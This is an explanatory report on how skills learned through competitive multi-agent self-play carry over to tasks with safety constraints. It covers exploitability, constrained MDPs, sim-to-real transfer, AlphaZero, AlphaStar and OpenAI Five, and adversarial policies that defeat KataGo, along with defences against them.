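# Transfer of skills from competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning to tasks with safety constraints

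## What does self-play teach, and what does a safety constraint demand?

Competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning trains software agents by having them play against one another. Programs trained this way have beaten leading human players at the board game Go and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. The worst outcome for an agent in such a game is losing. Tasks outside games usually have outcomes that must never happen, or only very rarely, whatever else the agent achieves. For example, a delivery robot must not run into people to save time, and a sales assistant must not lie to a customer to close a sale. Whether competitive skills help in such tasks depends on what competition rewards and what a safety constraint requires. Researchers define both precisely, in terms of different quantities.

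### Learning by playing copies of oneself

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes something about the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the total reward over time:

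$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For a single agent, this model is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A Markov game is the same model with several agents. Each has its own reward, and the next state depends on all their actions together. For any one agent, then, the others are part of the environment, and when they learn, its environment changes. This makes ordinary reinforcement learning unstable, and self-play, in which an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself, is one way of managing the difficulty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, fit the many published versions into one loop. For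 a two-player game it runs roughly like this:

1. The learner plays a batch of games against an opponent from a pool of stored policies.
2. Each game yields a score, made up of the rewards that the learner collected, including any for the final result.
3. An update rule changes the learner's network so that actions which led to good scores become more likely.
4. The training program stores a copy of the improved policy in the pool.
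5. It sets the probability of meeting each stored policy, sometimes after testing them against one another, and draws the next opponent.

A common update rule for step 3 is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Self-play methods differ mainly in step 5. The simplest version always picks the latest copy of the learner as the opponent. Fictitious self-play samples uniformly from all earlier copies. Prioritised versions favour opponents the learner still struggles to beat, for instance by weighting each one by (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against it. With this weighting, an opponent the learner beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten. League training also adds opponents trained in other ways.

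### Exploitability

How good is the policy that comes out? Game theory has a clean answer for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. A best response to an opponent is the policy that earns most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of them a best response to the other. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player the same expected payoff, v*, which is the value of the game. The exploitability of the first player's policy π is its shortfall from that value against the opponent best able to beat it:

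$$e(\pi)=v^{*}-\min_{\pi'}u(\pi,\pi')$$

where u(π, π′) is the expected payoff of π against π′. A policy with zero exploitability cannot do worse than the value of the game, whoever sits opposite.

Definitions of exploitability vary a little. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds the two players' shortfalls, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages them, so published figures for the same pair of policies can differ by a factor of two. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies considering the worst case on the grounds that someone who trains a policy by self-play cannot know which adversary it will later meet.

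Rock-paper-scissors illustrates exploitability. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the value of the game is 0. A player who always throws rock loses every game to an opponent who always throws paper, and so has an exploitability of 1. If the player instead throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best reply is still to always throw paper. Paper beats rock in half the games and loses to scissors in a quarter, so the opponent earns an average of ½ − ¼ = ¼ per game, which is the player's exploitability. A player who throws each with probability one third has an exploitability of 0.

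Self-play can go wrong in the same game. If training starts with a policy that always throws rock, and each new policy trains only against the latest one, the second policy throws paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each policy beats its predecessor in every game, so anyone tracking only that win rate would see steady progress, but every policy in the sequence has an exploitability of 1. Training against a wider pool of policies helps. Zhang and colleagues work through a method called double oracle, which finds the equilibrium of the small game among the policies already in the pool, then trains the next policy against that mixture. The pool grows from rock to rock and paper, and then to all three, when the mixture becomes one third of each, the equilibrium of the whole game.

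Nobody can do this calculation exactly for Go or StarCraft, because finding a true best response means searching the entire tree of possible games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent solely to beat one given policy. It learned to exploit an agent similar to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for board games. If the trained opponent wins, the policy is exploitable by at least that much, but if it fails, a better opponent may still exist.

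Two other limits are more serious for tasks with safety constraints. The guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games, and traffic is not one, since both drivers lose when their cars collide. Exploitability also measures only reward, so if a simulated race gives points for finishing first but none for leaving the other cars intact, a policy with zero exploitability may well ram them.

### A budget for harm, or none at all

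The standard model of a task with a safety constraint is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a second signal to the reward, the cost c. The cost might be 1 at every step at which a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give it, with a single cost, the problem is to

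$$\text{maximise } J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where d is the cost budget, the largest expected amount of violation that the policy may incur.

This budget limits only the average, so policies with very different collision patterns can meet it. Without discounting, and with d set at 0.1 per run, a policy that brushes an obstacle for a single step in every tenth run uses exactly the budget. So does a policy that has no collisions in 999 runs out of 1,000 but scrapes along a wall for 100 steps in the remaining one. Discounting also gives later collisions less weight, which may be sensible for money but is odd for injuries. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start.

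Under a hard constraint, which is stricter, the agent must never enter a failure state. A car, for example, might have to keep a safe minimum distance from every other road user at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, ranging from the expected total above to conditions that must hold with probability 1 at every step. No policy can satisfy a condition of that last type if the car's brakes can fail at random and nothing the policy does can make up for it. Hard constraints are also difficult to learn, so engineers often leave them to a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action before the machine carries it out.

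A limit on the probability of ever being unsafe lies between the two and is close, but not identical, to the expected-cost version. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects them by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and subtracting δ/(T + 1) at every step, where T + 1 is the number of steps in a run and δ is the tolerated probability. The total for a run is then the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the average total is at most zero, the average number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of even one unsafe step. (With a discount factor just below 1, the guarantee is slightly looser.) The converse does not hold. A policy that becomes unsafe in one run out of 100, and stays unsafe for 50 steps, meets a 1% limit on the probability but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, 50 times the corresponding budget of 0.01.

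### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Subtracting points for harm, by training on r − λc instead of r, discourages harm but still allows it when the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, whose weight is λ. If overtaking earns 10 points and a crash loses 50, the best policy overtakes whenever the chance of a crash is below one in five, regardless of how few crashes the designer intended to allow. Increasing λ lowers that threshold but doesn't prohibit crashes, and it may produce a car that never overtakes.

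Finding the right penalty weight λ is often enough, and many algorithms for constrained problems do little more than adjust λ during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. But for some simple tasks, no value of λ is right. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a coin to choose between its two available moves, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

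The two requirements could instead be replaced with bonuses for time in each region, with time at the base earning a reward of 1 per step. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the base at every chance. It then spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best by staying in that region for good. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so training has no basis for selecting the right one. No fixed pair of bonuses singles out a policy that does what the task requires. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adjusting the bonuses continually while the agent is at work and giving the policy their current values as an input, so that it switches behaviour when it falls behind on a requirement.

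They also note that suitable weights depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. In a Markov game, that response includes the other agents' behaviour, so a penalty tuned while the learner plays copies of itself is tuned to those copies. Expected cost also depends on the other agents, so a figure such as "0.05 collisions per run" describes a policy together with the opponents it met. For example, two cars that have both learned to give way at the last moment may never hit each other but may still hit a driver who does not give way.

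### What it means for a skill to transfer

"Transfer" covers three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Engineers can reuse the trained policy in a new setting with its weights fixed. Its safety record then matters directly, because people will encounter the same behaviour that produced that record.

A team can instead reuse only the training method. If self-play produced a strong racing agent, the team might build a traffic simulator and use self-play to train a new agent from scratch. Nothing the racing agent learned, good or bad, carries over. The new agent has its own reward and constraints, and the team has to measure its safety again.

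The remaining possibility is to reuse a skill after further training. A policy that has learned to control a car at the limit of its grip might be a good starting point for one that has to avoid accidents. But further training changes the network, so earlier measurements of its safety cost no longer describe it. Success after retraining shows that competition gave the agent a useful start, but not that the competitive policy was safe.

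Zero-shot transfer means using a trained policy in a new setting without further training. For safe transfer, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) requires the policy to stay within its cost budget in the real environment, even though it has never acted there.

### From simulation to the world

Self-play needs a great many games, and an agent that is still learning crashes often, so the training nearly always takes place in simulation. Moving the result onto hardware exposes the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance or safety when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two ideas that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference that this makes to a given policy:

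$$G_{\text{perf}}=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is not, provided that the policy does not depend on details the simulator gets wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues list several such details, including friction and contact, the lag of real motors, the drop in battery voltage under load, and people, whom simulators usually represent as simple agents with fixed patterns of movement. Optimisation makes the problem worse because a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting these errors. The formula for the performance gap compares returns, and a policy could earn the same return in simulation and reality but cause more harm in one of them. A small performance gap is therefore no evidence that a constraint still holds.

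The usual remedy is domain randomisation. The designer trains the policy across many versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction, delays and sensor noise, in the hope that reality will look like one more version. This has made some impressive transfers possible, including drone racing at the level of human champions. However, *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that more randomisation makes a policy more robust but also more cautious, which limits how well it can race. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that randomisation only varies the parameters within one physics engine, so it cannot produce soft bodies if that engine treats every body as rigid.

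Constraints add a further problem, because the designer normally applies the budget to the average cost over all the simulated versions. With a budget of 1, a policy passes if it incurs a cost of 0 in half the versions and 2 in the other half. If the real world resembles the second half, the policy's cost is twice the budget. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics in the situations the policy encounters.

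They also tested this on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with policies trained only in simulation. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the cost budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. Their method adds to the cost wherever the randomised simulators predict different next states, which steers the policy away from situations that the simulators model badly. Policies trained with it stayed within budget on both machines. The test was small, with five real trials for the car and ten for the robot, but the failure of ordinary randomisation is hard to dismiss because it recurred on the robot when they changed the learning algorithm to PPO.

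Neither machine had an opponent, whereas in competitive training the designer must also simulate the other agents. Training against a pool of earlier copies varies the opponents roughly as domain randomisation varies friction, but only within the range of behaviour that self-play happens to generate. The question for the evidence from games, robots, roads, aircraft and language models is whether safety measured against training opponents holds when the task, the physics or the opponents change.

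## How well do agents trained on Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 generalise within their games?

A trained policy is most likely to transfer when the rules stay the same and only the opponents, the map or the characters change. There is no sim-to-real gap, and the reward still measures what the designers care about. A policy that fails under these conditions is unlikely to cope with driving in traffic. The three best-known self-play systems differ a good deal in how much of their game they covered and how their developers tested them.

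### AlphaZero: one method, three networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses both outputs to explore promising lines of play, and the program favours the moves that the search visited most. Training then shifts the move probabilities towards the search's choices and the estimate towards the actual result. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started each network from random play, gave it no knowledge of the game except the rules, and used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games.

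AlphaZero played 100 games against each of three other programs. It beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins and 8 losses. At Go, it won 60 games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. AlphaGo, a still earlier DeepMind program, beat a human world champion at Go in 2016.

Silver and colleagues also started chess matches from the 12 openings most common in human play, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of them. This is some evidence that AlphaZero's skill is broad, although it had already found and played all 12 openings during training.

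AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each of Go, chess and shogi, with the same architecture and almost the same settings, so the training method carried over from Go to chess, rather than the trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one architecture can play all three. Reusing a trained network is harder. *AlphaViT* (2024) cites 2021 experiments by Soemers and colleagues in which networks transferred well between board sizes and minor variants of a game. Between games with substantially different rules, they transferred poorly and sometimes did worse than networks trained without transfer, even after further training. *AlphaViT* also reports that networks trained on small boards were a useful starting point for larger ones, but its experiments did not extend to Go's full 19×19 board.

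### AlphaStar and its league

StarCraft II is a real-time war game that hides most of the opponent's activity. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the full game. DeepMind first trained a network for each race to imitate human moves from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone produced agents that outranked 84% of human players on average.

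League training came next. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, which makes twelve learners in all. Only the main agents went on to play humans. The exploiters' job was to find strategies that beat the others, even if those strategies would fail against anyone else. Training ran as follows:

1. Every learner started as a copy of the imitation policy.
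2. A central program drew each learner's next opponent, by rules that depended on the learner's type.
3. The learner updated its policy from the result, which counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It also paid a penalty for departing from the imitation policy.
4. From time to time the program froze a copy of the learner and added it to the league as a permanent opponent.
5. After adding a copy, an exploiter could go back to the imitation policy and start looking for a different weakness.

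| Learner | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games); all past players, mostly the hardest (50%); main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters (15%) | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their earlier copies if it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
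| League exploiter | All past players, mostly the hardest | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | One time in four |

Weighting opponents by difficulty stops a main agent from wasting games on players it always beats. But a newly reset exploiter would lose nearly every game against a strong main agent and learn little. When its win rate is below 20%, it therefore plays half its games against earlier copies of the main agents, weighted by x(1 − x), where x is again the learner's win rate against that copy. A copy it beats half the time then appears almost three times as often as one it beats in one game out of ten.

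Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a reduced setting with one map and one race. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating (higher is stronger) of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with games against past opponents. However, agents trained by plain self-play were much more likely to lose the ability to beat earlier versions of themselves. Their win rate against the hardest earlier version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that included past opponents. Adding both types of exploiter raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Human data made the largest difference, since an agent trained without it reached only 149. Much of AlphaStar's range of strategies therefore came from people, and a team applying league training to another task may not have comparable human data to start from.

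The full league ran for 44 days, with 16,000 simultaneous matches for each learner, and produced almost 900 frozen players. The final agents then played 30 games per race against people on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. They reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three races and outranked 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar played on four of the seven maps then in use, although DeepMind (2019) announced that it had played under "the same maps and conditions as human players". Blizzard, the game's publisher, had changed the selection a few weeks earlier, and the team chose not to retrain. Human players may also limit themselves to four maps, so the contest was fair, but it did not test whether the agents could generalise to unfamiliar maps.

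AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. A follow-up paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gives the exploiters specific goals and reports that they become much better at finding weaknesses, so AlphaStar's own exploiters had probably missed some.

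### OpenAI Five and the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which was trained over ten months with almost no human data. Five copies of one network each controlled one hero. The team played 80% of its games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older versions. The training program also randomly varied the heroes, their starting strength and their equipment, a form of domain randomisation.

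OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2 with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. The system followed fixed scripts for which items to buy and the order in which to improve each hero's abilities.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The developers then let the public play it online for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if the 3,140 wins in which opponents abandoned the game are excluded. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in 42 games altogether. No other test described here let so many members of the public try whatever they liked, although they were still limited to the same 17 heroes.

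A second result from the same project shows that an agent's record against humans is poor evidence of its worst-case performance. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computing power, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the teams share the two sides of the map equally, the value of the game is 0 and OpenAI Five's exploitability is at least 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Nobody had trained the new agent specifically to exploit OpenAI Five, although other researchers later trained agents to exploit strong Go programs.

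The developers also tested whether training required a small pool of heroes. Training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. But they measured skill on the smallest set of heroes, so the test doesn't show whether a policy can play a hero it has never trained with.

### Changing the hero

Researchers have tested agents with unfamiliar heroes in Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type as Dota 2. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a one-against-one version with 20 heroes. Each pairing of the agent's hero with an opponent's hero is a separate task, which gives 400 tasks with the same map and goal.

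A policy trained with PPO to play the hero Diaochan won 90% of its games against another Diaochan, controlled by a program that the game's designers wrote and that plays about as well as an entry-level human. The policy then played 98 matches in each new pairing without further training. When the opponent changed hero, the win rate dropped sharply, and against two of the heroes it was zero. It also dropped when the policy had to control a different hero, again to zero for two heroes. This is less surprising, because the same button then triggers a different skill. The drop against new opponents is more troubling for anyone hoping to reuse a policy, because the agent's own hero and controls had not changed and the opponent was no better than an entry-level player.

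Training on five pairings instead of one improved the results across all 20 tests, as did distillation, in which one network learns to imitate several specialists. The win rate came close to 100% for some heroes, but the example Wei and colleagues give, Buzhihuowu, was one of the five used in training, so the gains elsewhere are better evidence of generalisation.

### Battles that an agent can memorise

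For years the usual test for teams of learning agents was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 short battles that leaves out StarCraft's economy. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only the area around it, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. In one battle, three long-range units have to retreat from five close-range fighters and shoot them as they give chase. SMAC involves cooperation against a fixed opponent, not self-play, but it shows how easily a high win rate can be mistaken for general skill.

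By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every game on most maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that the agents needed little information about the battlefield. They trained policies that received only the current time step and the identity of the unit they controlled. Such a policy can learn that unit 3 should attack at step 12, but it cannot react to the enemy. On several maps these policies did as well as policies with full observations, and they failed to learn a good strategy on only four of the 14 maps.

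A fixed sequence of moves could win repeatedly because units on each map always started in the same places and the battles contained little randomness. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this in another way. They took networks that had learned to predict the team's future reward and trained new networks to reproduce those predictions without seeing any feature of the battle. For most of a battle, the new networks' error was only 5–10% of the average prediction.

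Their replacement, SMACv2, draws new teams and starting positions for every battle. Sometimes the two sides mirror each other across the map, and sometimes enemies surround the agents' units. Each type of unit also has its true sight and attack ranges, except that close-range fighters' attack ranges are raised to a set minimum. Blind policies could not learn a good strategy on any SMACv2 map. The standard algorithms won about half their games when the sides were equal and very few with 20 units against 23. Those scores come from 2022 algorithms after 10 million training steps, so they don't show what the best methods can do in 2026.

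Even SMACv2 tests only a modest kind of generalisation. The battles are new, but each type of unit is as likely to appear in testing as in training, and the enemy still follows the built-in program. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with SMAC-HARD, a 2024 benchmark that varies the opponent's behaviour. Researchers using SMAC-HARD can edit the enemy's strategy and have the computer choose among several strategies at random. According to *HLSMAC* (2025), SMAC-HARD was a response to algorithms that exploit the weaknesses of a static opponent.

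Other recent tests vary the opponents further. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the built-in program with other learning algorithms, either one at a time or as a mixed group. *SLICR* (2026) adds frozen, previously trained enemy teams to SMAC-HARD, much like AlphaStar's pool of past players. Researchers also still use SMACv2, for instance in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Because the newer tests use different opponents, a win rate on one is weak evidence of performance on another, and there is no shared scale for measuring how much generalisation has changed since 2022.

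### What the game does for the agent

None of these tests measures whether an agent can respect a limit, because the software enforces the limits. AlphaZero has the rules built in, and its search considers only legal moves. Honor of Kings Arena lists the legal actions at each step, leaving out any skill that is still recharging. OpenAI Five chose from a list of actions that its developers had already filtered, and if it still picked an invalid target, nothing happened. Few real limits work this way; for example, a driver can turn a car's steering wheel towards a pedestrian.

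SMAC normally blocks an attack unless the enemy is within range. Ellis and colleagues tested a harder version of SMACv2, in which agents could not always see an enemy that a teammate had spotted. Hiding this information made little difference until they removed the block. They believe the block had encouraged agents to put heavy weight on attacking, since an attack could go ahead only when it was possible. If so, the agents had learned to rely on the block instead of learning when an attack was allowed. A policy trained behind a safety filter could come to depend on the filter in the same way, though in SMACv2 an invalid attack only wasted a turn.

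AlphaStar had a limit that more closely resembles a safety constraint. To keep the contest fair, a monitoring layer allowed the agent at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. The agent adapted to the limit by learning which actions were worth taking. But the layer made it impossible to exceed the limit, and training gave the agent no reason to stay within it if the layer were removed.

Losing also does little harm in these games. AlphaStar received a reward of −1 for every defeat, and the next match started afresh. Self-play relies on this because the agent learns what works by losing an enormous number of games.

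Games do sometimes penalise conduct, however. OpenAI Five received 5 points for winning, but lost 1 point whenever its hero died and 2 whenever the team lost its courier, a unit that carries items. For a time, a hero also lost 0.15 points for every second it spent outside its assigned part of the map. Berner and colleagues chose most of these rewards and penalties because experienced players regard the events as good or bad for a team's chances, and scoring them speeds up learning.

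Other rewards can outweigh these penalties, so they don't act as limits. The penalty for a death also shrinks as the match goes on, because the training program multiplies every reward except the one for the final result by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, a death subtracts about 0.22 points instead of 1. The program also subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. When teammates share their rewards fully and each side loses one hero at the same moment, the two penalties cancel out. That makes sense in a contest, but if a delivery robot knocks someone over, an accident involving a competitor's robot doesn't make up for the harm.

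The trained agent behaved as these reward values would suggest. Human players tend to be cautious when their hero is badly hurt, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge precisely when an attack by a weakened hero was worth the risk. That skill might be useful in a task with a cost budget, but the agent learned it by treating its own heroes' deaths as losses to weigh against gains. Gran Turismo, a racing game in which developers have penalised collisions with other cars, is a closer test of conduct towards others.

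## Why do winning policies fail against unfamiliar opponents and partners?

Training corrects a policy only in situations that come up in its training games. In self-play, copies of the policy choose both sides' moves, so situations that no copy would steer towards rarely come up, and bad responses to them can go uncorrected. An unfamiliar opponent can make these situations common, so the policy often has to act where it has had almost no practice.

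In two-player zero-sum games, idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where a policy has no weakness to exploit. Real training, however, proceeds by small improvements and may stop at a pair of policies that no small change would improve, even though a completely different opponent would win easily.

### Winning by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) looked for opponents that make winning policies fail in three simulated sports between two robots: a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. Other researchers had already trained the players for at least 680 million time steps by self-play against randomly chosen older versions. Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained an attacker against it. Freezing the victim made this an ordinary single-agent problem, so they could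 train the attacker with PPO. They did so for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

In the blocking game, the attacker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The attacker lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without either robot touching the other.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78% of games, compared with 47% when it could observe its opponent's position. The attacker had evidently been winning through what the runner observed, but those same observations were useful in ordinary play.

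Opponents usually could not win just by behaving strangely. Those that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the blocking and sumo games, although they won as many as 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs. The trained attacks worked better on some victims than on others. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two other victims did better against it than against ordinary opponents.

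Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in the blocking game from 87% to around 10%. The runner then played poorly against the normal blocker, but mixing normal games into the training largely solved this. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each retrained runner. The new attackers won at least as often as the original had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

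These robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weakness might have reflected a lack of skill. Go offered a better test.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Go players take turns to place stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights:

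1. The attacker's network started from random values and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own turns.
2. Whenever the attacker's search considered KataGo's reply to a move, it took the reply from KataGo's network. An ordinary self-play search would have assumed that the opponent played like the attacker.
3. The first opponents were early, weaker versions of KataGo. Once the attacker won often enough, the training program moved it on to later versions, and then allowed KataGo more search.

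The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, the attacker lost every game.

A new attacker trained against the patched version of KataGo exposed a more serious weakness. It placed a small group of stones, induced KataGo to build a ring around them, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A safety monitor that relied on the program's own estimate of danger would have given almost no warning.

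More search helped KataGo, but not enough to prevent losses. The results below are for KataGo without the patch. A "visit" is roughly one position KataGo examines before a move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions where KataGo, using a million visits, had chosen a move that lost its last chance to win. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits, calculated the same way as for OpenAI Five, is at least about 0.95 out of 1.

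The attacker beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, and a public version ranked at about the level of a novice after more than 2,300 games. Since KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, these results form another rock-paper-scissors cycle. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade in Go as players improved.

With no further training, the attacker also won games against other programs, 8 of 132 against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which even the best humans almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a Go expert, then learned the method from the game records. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest then available on the Go server KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

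In an online discussion, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer argued that all these programs had learned the same wrong way of judging whether a group of stones would survive. Another participant objected that this was guesswork because nobody had reverse-engineered the networks. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence for the developer's view. They compared the network's internal activity for a ring of stones and for a nearly identical position in which one stone broke the ring. The activity differed strongly in a few places in one layer, and training on rings changed it in the same places. This helps locate the fault but does not explain how the network judges groups.

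### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker eventually lost all 50 test games against an updated network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of this defence and added two of their own. They trained new attackers against each, with these results:

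| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
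| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different kind of network | Ring, adapted to it | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such illegal moves.

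In each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each version of KataGo learned to win over 95% of games against the attacker it had practised on. But it handled slightly different rings badly, even though human players find all of them about equally easy. The defence did make attacks harder when KataGo searched more. Most of the computing went into finding attacks, which took 18 times as much as training the defender.

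KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for survival that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players when given plenty of search, but it also lost to a ring attack. The original attacker, which had not been trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs handled rings better in 720 games against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable.

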